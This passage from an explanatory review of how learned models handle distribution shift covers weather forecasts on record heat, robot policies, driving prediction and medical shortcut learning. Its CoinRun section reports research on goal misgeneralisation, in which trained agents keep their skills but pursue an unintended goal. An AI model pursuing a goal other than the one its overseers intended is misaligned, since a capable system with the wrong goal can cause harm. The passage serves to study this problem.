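Two replies appeared in October 2026, one from Van Velthoven and colleagues and one from Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Both argue that underestimating records is not by itself evidence of failed extrapolation. A deterministic model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and on days that turn out to be extreme, the outcome is above that average.

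Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The ideal single forecast is 38 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. Over many such days, the ones that break the record average about 41 °C, so the ideal forecast looks about 3 °C too cold on them, and the apparent error grows if only even hotter days are selected.

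| Days selected | Share of days | Average temperature | Apparent error of the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | −6.6 °C |

The apparent error grows almost linearly with the margin, as in the results of Zhang and colleagues, even though this forecast is neither capped nor faulty. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a given state of knowledge, raising the threshold either leaves the apparent error unchanged or makes it more negative, whatever the shape of the distribution.

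This explains why the errors of the learned models grow, but not why those of HRES grew much less. Wessel and colleagues reply that HRES is one physical simulation rather than an average, so it does not smooth out extremes. But if HRES were a random draw from the same distribution, its forecasts on the record-breaking days would also average 38 °C, so the difference must have another source. HRES may run warmer than the learned models in these situations, its starting data may contain information that theirs lack, or the learned models may really be worse at extremes.

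Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the selection problem. They compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. They also varied the threshold for announcing a record and counted both missed records and false alarms, and HRES did better again. These checks are harder to dismiss than the growing errors, though their results depend on which data count as the truth.

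### Two versions of the weather

No one has measured the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with an estimate, such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. The operational analysis is the starting state of ECMWF's daily high-resolution forecasts, and it comes from a newer and more detailed version of ECMWF's physics-based model than ERA5 does. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice and scored the learned models against ERA5, and HRES against the operational analysis.

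Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model on both datasets. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of forecasts two days ahead. The records are the same each time, and only the data used to measure the error change.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against operational analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against operational analysis (m/s) |
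|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES is the worst model against ERA5 and the best against the operational analysis. The same reversal occurs over all days, so it is not specific to records. It also persists when the comparison covers only cases where both models forecast record heat. Zhang and colleagues had found HRES ahead in a test that scored every model on the operational analysis, but that is the dataset that favours HRES. (One of the learned models in that test, the operational GraphCast, had some training on it too.)

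The result for wind is more robust. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records whichever dataset defined the records or measured the errors. However, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5 on cases where both models forecast record wind, so the ranking still depends on how researchers choose the cases.

### Scoring probabilities on every day

Many forecasting centres run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. The share of forecasts above the record gives the probability of breaking it. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, which makes comparison with physics-based models fairer because both then give a range of possible outcomes.

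A fair score for these probabilities has to include days when no record is broken. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. In the example, the true chance of a record is 16%. On record-breaking days, a forecaster who always gives 16% scores 0.71, while one who always gives 100% scores 0. Over all days, the first forecaster averages 0.13 and the second 0.84.

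The Brier score ignores how far the temperature exceeds the record. To include this, both replies use a score that adds up the errors in the forecast distribution above a threshold u:

∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, x is the observed temperature, and 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. If no record falls, any probability that the forecast gave to temperatures above u still counts against it.

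Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They used the operational analysis as the reference. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Records implied by the forecast probabilities, per 100 observed | Improvement in Brier score over physics |
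|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 68 | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 139 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 105 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 103 | 24% |

The first column is weaker evidence than the Brier score because it, too, covers only days that broke a record. In the earlier example, all 50 members of even an ideal ensemble would be below the observed temperature on 12% of the days above 40 °C and 60% of those above 42 °C. An ensemble can also miss fewer records by predicting too many, as the corrected physics ensemble does. On the Brier score, which covers every day, the learned ensembles beat both versions of the physics ensemble.

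The two learned ensembles also did better than the uncorrected physics ensemble against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records lay above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Station data matter because ERA5 and the operational analysis often disagree about which cases are records. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the physics ensemble.

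A weakness of the test by Wessel and colleagues is that WeatherNext 2 may have been trained on temperatures from 2018 to 2021 that were at least as high as some of the 2022 records. The test defined records using data up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the model's archived 2022 forecasts come from a version trained on data up to 2021.

### Further past the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from 1979 to 2021. They compared four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, with the physics ensemble for 2022. They also raised the threshold beyond the record, measuring the increase in standard deviations of that month's highest value from year to year. For example, if a place's July record is 40 °C and the standard deviation is 1.5 °C, the threshold two standard deviations past the record is 43 °C.

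When scored against ERA5, all four learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records. For heat two days ahead, they scored 18–34% better at the record and 55–62% better two units past it. For cold, they scored 34–41% better at the record and 20–42% better two units past it. Three of the four also scored 16–19% better at the wind record, but small GenCast scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two units past the wind record, two of those three scored slightly worse than the physics ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

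Only 28 cases over land exceeded the heat record by two units or more, and on these WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 17.9% worse than the physics ensemble's by a score that covers the full distribution. The physics ensemble predicted 8.3 times as many of these extreme cases as ERA5 contained, so WeatherNext 2 gained its overall advantage on the days without such heat. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but the learned models' growing advantage for heat does not show that they became better at predicting the most extreme days.

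Part of the advantage may also come from using ERA5 to set the record thresholds, which favours models trained on ERA5. When Van Velthoven and colleagues measured the outcomes with the operational analysis instead, the three models trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than the physics ensemble at the heat record but mostly better at thresholds further above it.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published comparisons and concluded that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, although the evidence is narrow. Their formal review excluded preprints, including both October replies. Together, the replies show that the best learned ensembles were at least competitive on record heat in 2022, while the case for physics-based models remains stronger for extreme wind. A single year can't settle either question, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out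 limits to extrapolation.

### Records that are new only locally

A temperature of 40 °C broke records in Britain in July 2022 but is ordinary in many hotter places. A model trained on the whole globe has learned from many such days, and may only have to apply what it learned there to a new location. Success on local records can therefore come from translocation, as with the rain in Dubai. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point about their own test, and add that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

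The withheld cyclones are a harder test, because the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms had no examples of them from any region. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extreme events and retrain the model. Until someone does this for the newer ensembles, it will be unclear whether their good scores on record heat come from extrapolation or from reusing what they learned from hotter places.

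### Strong cyclones, weak winds

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. All reached hurricane strength but were not necessarily stronger than the storms in the training data, so the study concerns rare events more than unprecedented ones. It also includes only storms that occurred, so it cannot measure false alarms.

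The learned models predicted storm tracks better than the physics ensemble. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts. GenCast did so for 78%. But both models underestimated the strongest winds, whereas the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis on average.

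The training data may partly explain this, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. FGN and GenCast were later trained on the operational analysis, which has stronger winds, but the storms they predicted still resembled those in ERA5. Both models did reproduce the link between stronger winds and lower pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis.

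*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric data. Its developers report that it predicts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model, despite its much coarser input. If independent tests confirm this, the weak winds in earlier models were due at least partly to their training data rather than to a general limit on learned forecasts.

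### Learned climate models under warming

Translocation has a limit in a warming climate. Britain can come to resemble places that are hotter today, but the future climate of the hottest and most humid places has no present-day counterpart. In *Using Machine Learning to Parameterize Moist Convection* (2018), Paul O'Gorman and John Dwyer demonstrated this limit with a simplified climate model. They replaced the model's rules for convection, the rising of warm, moist air, with a random forest trained to imitate them. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and, like a single tree, cannot predict values outside the range of those in its training data.

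The random forest failed to reproduce the changes in a warmer climate when it was trained only on the model's ordinary climate, which had no equivalent of the warmer tropics. Training on both climates solved the problem. Training on the warm climate alone also solved it, because conditions outside the tropics in that climate resembled those of the tropics in the ordinary one.

Changing a network's inputs can bring a warmer climate closer to its training data. Air can hold roughly 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so after 4 degrees it can hold about 31% more, and the amount of vapour often exceeds anything in the training data. Relative humidity, the amount as a share of the maximum, changes much less. In *Climate-invariant machine learning* (2024), Tom Beucler and colleagues used relative humidity and similar physically motivated quantities as inputs, and their networks stayed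 accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric models. Like the periodic inputs that let a network continue a sine wave, this method depends on someone knowing the right quantity. The team tested the networks' predictions outside a running climate model, and a network that is accurate in such tests can still cause errors to build up when it runs inside one.

Learned weather models can also lose the effect of a different climate within a day. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) examines the 2017 storm that led to the emergency at California's Oroville Dam. The researchers started several learned models from versions of the storm adjusted to a future and a pre-industrial climate, and compared their results with a physics-based model's. In the future climate test, two models, AFNO and SFNO, had lost almost all of the difference from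 the present after 24 hours. In the milder pre-industrial test, the learned models also showed weaker changes than the physics-based model for much of the storm.

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), which Henn and colleagues described in 2026, specifies a common set of simulations for learned climate models, including some with warmer oceans. Comparing the results can show which models respond differently to the same warming. Identifying the correct response is harder, because nobody has observations from a much warmer climate, and the physics-based simulations used instead have errors.

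## Agents and robots in unfamiliar environments

When a robot or a game-playing program makes an error, it changes the situation it faces next. If a robot's hand stops slightly to the left of a cup, the next camera image shows the hand in the wrong place, and the training data may contain few such images. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong, and such an error takes the robot further from its training data. A learned weather model can also drift away from its training data, because it takes its own forecasts as inputs, but its errors do not affect the actual weather.

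Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step. If its inputs come from a fixed list, it makes an average of one mistake in 1,000 steps. If its first mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is also wrong, the average rises to 368. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that when a model copies demonstrations, the number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the task's length. This is the worst case, and a model that can recover from mistakes does better. A robot that misses a cup, for example, can often try again.

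### Unseen levels of familiar games

Researchers often train game-playing programs, called agents, by reinforcement learning. For years they tested agents on the same game levels used in training, so an agent could score highly by memorising a series of moves. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, 16 simple video games with software that generates new levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million steps, and tested them on the full range of levels that the software can produce.

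In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. An agent trained on 100 levels spends an average of two million steps on each, compared with only 20,000 when it trains on 10,000 levels. Larger networks also did better on new levels.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that always played the levels in the same order, roughly as in the older Atari benchmark. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

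Procgen was an important correction, but the shift it tests is mild. The training and test levels come from the same generator, so the gap is ordinary overfitting to a small sample. (The games of ARC-AGI-3 are further from one another, because their rules differ as well as their layouts.)

### The right skill and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the shift larger by changing where the coin appears in the Procgen game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, the only source of reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, but in the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

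The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They contrast it with capability failure, where the agent no longer does anything sensible. They think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

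The reward was correct throughout. Moving right and reaching the coin earned the same reward on every training level, and because of this spurious correlation, training did not favour pursuing the coin over moving right. In a related experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, although either choice was consistent with its training.

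Breaking the correlation in just 2% of training levels, by placing the coin at random, greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins everywhere else. But a small amount of variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner unless the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

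"Move right" describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "go to the wall at the end of the level". The agent consists of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the final wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

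### What a falling score leaves open

A lower score alone does not show whether an agent has lost its skill or is pursuing the wrong goal. For example, two hypothetical agents might play 100 levels in which the coins have been moved and each coin is worth 10 points.

| Invented agent | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, but heads for the end | 55 | 42 | 3 | 5.5 |
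| Heads for the coin, but is clumsy | 55 | 0 | 45 | 5.5 |

The skilled agent needs training levels with the coin in other places, while the clumsy one needs more practice with obstacles. Researchers have to record where each attempt ended, as well as the score, to tell the two agents apart.

To judge whether an agent is seeking the coin, readers also need to know how often it would hit the coin by accident, since many coins lie on the way to the end. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by calculating how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so it did not ignore the coin completely. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar result for its own agent, which got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The 59.1% alone therefore does not show how often the agent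 was looking for coins. The paper suggests that the small difference may come just from avoiding monsters and lava, and shows the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. It compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed program without one. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 7% to one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually have to judge directly from the agent's behaviour.

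### A robot in three new homes

Robots now often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence reported that their π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. This is one of the strongest claims made for such a model.

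The training data included about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other robots and captioned web images. In the final test, a robot did tasks such as putting dishes in a sink, with 10 trials of each task in each of three real homes. Black and colleagues report that it consistently succeeded.

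The homes were new, but all the scored tasks were in the training data. The scoring also gives partial credit. In the dishes task, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four but placed none in the sink would score 50%.

If a robot fully completed a task in 8 of 10 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. More trials in the same kitchen would narrow this range but would not show how much the success rate varies between homes. A robot that worked in only 37% of homes would still have a 5% chance of working in each of three homes chosen at random.

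A further experiment in mock homes gives better evidence about exposure. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the model trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This comparison holds the difficulty of the rooms constant, as Koh and colleagues did with wheat fields, and suggests that little of the 104-location model's remaining error came from the rooms being unfamiliar.

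The robot also had to pick up kinds of objects it had not handled in training, such as a funnel and safety goggles. Its performance on these objects fell significantly when Black and colleagues left the web data out of training. They suggest that the web data contain broad knowledge of objects. If so, the model may have seen funnels in its training images even though the robot had never handled one.

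The company ran all these tests itself and excluded some trials it had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. It does report several weaknesses, including the robots' difficulty with unfamiliar drawer handles and their tendency to open and close a drawer repeatedly. The evidence would be much stronger if an outside team chose the homes and counted every trial.

### Small changes to a standard benchmark

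University researchers who did not build these models have tested several of them in simulation. The usual benchmark, LIBERO, tests robots on their training tasks, with starting positions that differ too little for a person to notice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made larger changes and ran 50 trials per task. They report that some models, including a version of π0.5, had success rates above 90% on LIBERO, but that these rates fell to nearly zero when the researchers moved the objects further or changed the task. The abstract gives the figure as 0.0%, but π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials with moved objects on one set of tasks.

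Some of the failures resemble the CoinRun agent's. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, it still picked up the bottle.

These results do not contradict the tests in real homes. The version of π0.5 tested in LIBERO-PRO had presumably been trained further on LIBERO's nearly fixed scenes, where memorising positions is enough, whereas the household version had learned from about 100 homes.

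*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of each of seven kinds of change on ten models. The table shows the results for five of these changes and four of the models.

| Success rate (%) | Unchanged | New camera view | New arm position | Reworded instruction | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
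| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, though some doubled the camera's distance. A camera on the robot's wrist helped because its close-up view changes little when the main camera moves.

The fairly high scores on reworded instructions are misleading, because on one set of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero. The robot could still grasp objects, but it tended to go for the original one.

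Combining changes also consistently lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by more than would be expected if their effects were independent. For example, two changes with independent effects that each cut success to 80% of its usual rate would together cut it to 64%.

More varied training helped with most of the changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which raised its overall score on their benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new arm positions. The training and test scenes came from the same software, so the gains show the effect of training on a given kind of change but don't measure how well the model would handle a new kind.

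*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trained a model only on the original LIBERO scenes and found that it handled visual changes in LIBERO-Plus much better. The model was still weak on reworded instructions and new arm positions. The method's developers ran this test themselves.

### Re-splitting recorded traffic

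Self-driving cars need to predict where other road users will go and which movements are safe. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict such movements, using about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo. They measured one property of every scene, held out the scenes at one extreme for testing, and trained the models on the rest. This split meets the distance check.

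Three test splits each held out a different kind of driving scene. The first held out the 15% of scenes with the most road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour, and removed those road users from the test scenes. The second held out the 15% with the highest scores for safety relevance. The third converted each road map into a network and held out the most distinct groups of layouts, which were mostly long, straight roads. A random split served as a control.

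The table gives the four main models' average change from familiar scenes to held-out ones. Position error is the distance between the true final position and the closest of six predictions. A collision means a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

| Held-out scenes | Position error, four models | Position error, simple baseline | Collision rate, four models |
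|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.4% | +1% | +1% |
| Most background road users | +23% | +12% | −24% |
| Most safety-relevant | +13% | +3% | +30% |
| Distinct road layouts | +17% | −5% | −5% |

The simple baseline receives only the car's own past path, which makes it a useful check on whether the held-out scenes are just harder. Removing background road users cannot affect it, so its 12% increase in error on those scenes must have another cause, which probably also explains part of the other models' 23% increase. On distinct road layouts, the baseline's error fell while the other models' errors rose by 8% to 37%. Harder scenes are therefore unlikely to explain that rise, and the models had probably learned something about maps that did not transfer.

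As in TableShift, a model whose error increases only slightly can still be inaccurate. The baseline's error on distinct layouts was 7.7 metres, compared with 2.9 for Wayformer, the most accurate model. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shift, but they trained each model only once per split, so some differences could be due to chance in training. Repeated runs would matter most for the smaller changes.

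These tests also leave out the problem that separates acting from predicting, because the scenes are recordings and a bad prediction doesn't affect what happens next. In a moving car, a bad prediction could cause a late turn, which could put the car in a position on the road that few of the recordings contain.

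## Medical models in new hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on data from an institution that did not supply its training data. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually differs from those that supplied the training data. Its patients may be older or sicker, its scanners may come from another manufacturer, and its staff may record the same illness differently. Treatment also leaves traces in the data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model trained on X-rays of treated patients may learn to detect the tube, and then miss the condition in an emergency department, where nobody has inserted one yet.

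External validation tests models on shifts that occur in practice, in settings where errors can harm patients. But hospitals differ in many ways at once, so researchers can rarely attribute a drop in accuracy to a single cause.

### Ranking patients and estimating risk

The usual measure of performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged.

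A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the disease occurs, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have it. A model can rank patients equally well in two hospitals but be badly calibrated in one, for example because the disease is rarer there.

A change in prevalence (the share of patients with the disease) also changes how many alarms are true. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity, s) and stays silent for 90% of the others (its specificity, c). With prevalence p, the share of alarms that are true is

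sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

| Prevalence | True alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

If only the prevalence has changed and the disease looks the same in both hospitals (label shift), a simple correction restores calibration. It multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the odds of disease in the new hospital divided by the odds in the old one. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, that factor is (1/99) / (1/9) = 1/11, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 8.3%. The correction does not change the ranking of patients, so it cannot help a model that ranks them badly.

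A model's AUC can fall in a new hospital while the share of its alarms that are correct rises. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of the images showed it, and tested it at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% did. The AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695. With the alarm threshold set at each hospital to detect 95% of cases, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 1.5% to 40%. Pneumonia was so common at Mount Sinai that an alarm for every image would have been right 34% of the time.

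### Models that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained neural networks on one or both of the larger collections and kept the Indiana images for testing.

| AUC, by training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
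| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The internal test overstated how well the network trained on both collections could detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on that test and 0.815 in Indiana. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the other images came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the lungs at all, gave an AUC of 0.861. Within either hospital, where this ranking is useless, the network scored only 0.733 and 0.805, so it did no worse in Indiana than in the hospitals it was trained on.

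A separate network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41% against 33%), so even a model built for a single hospital could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

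To test whether differences in prevalence cause networks to use such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets with equal numbers of NIH and Mount Sinai patients. Pneumonia prevalence was 5% overall in every set, but the split between the hospitals varied. When prevalence was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is unusually good evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed nothing else. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the two hospitals, since Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the other three unequal training sets also gave lower AUCs there than the balanced one.

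Early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of the same problem. Many learned from sick patients' X-rays from one source and healthy patients' X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 images, mostly from scientific publications, with 112,120 older ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections in the same region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

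DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 or 0.70 on the other, depending on which dataset they were trained on. Simpler models had the same weakness. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had found abnormal, so a difference in what the labels meant is unlikely to explain it.

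They then edited the images, swapping the left-right markers of an infected and an uninfected patient in one pair. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the prediction much less. The edit shows that the network responds to the markers, but one pair of images cannot show how often they determine its prediction.

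A model can also pass an external test by using a shortcut that works in both the training hospital and the new one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals too. If infected patients are more often men in both hospitals, or more often X-rayed from the front, a model can score above chance on both without using any information from the lungs. External validation therefore tests whether predictions transfer, but researchers need other evidence to establish why.

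Removing the markers would not solve the problem. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as shortcuts. A model can also lose accuracy without moving to a new hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from a period ending in February 2021, and 0.67 on a set from the same institution that ran until January 2022.

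### A sepsis model in daily use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to many American hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

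The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alarms in 18% of hospital stays, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%). Only 12% of its alarms were correct. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alarm would have been most useful.

Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the two evaluations measured, rather than a failure to transfer. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria and discarded scores from after the intervention. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis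 may have come from doctors who already suspected it. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the disagreement was about definitions. Nobody has separated the effect of the stricter definition from that of the new hospital. Results at other hospitals varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external AUCs.

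In 2022, Epic replaced the model with a boosted-tree model that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four American health systems after they switched to the new model.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
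|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUCs match or exceed Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 at almost every site. The new model also beat the old one at every site on the same patients, for whom the old model's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But all four systems had tuned the new model on local data before using it, so the study cannot show how it would perform without tuning. By the exposure check, this is a test on later patients from familiar hospitals, so it supports local training more than transfer.

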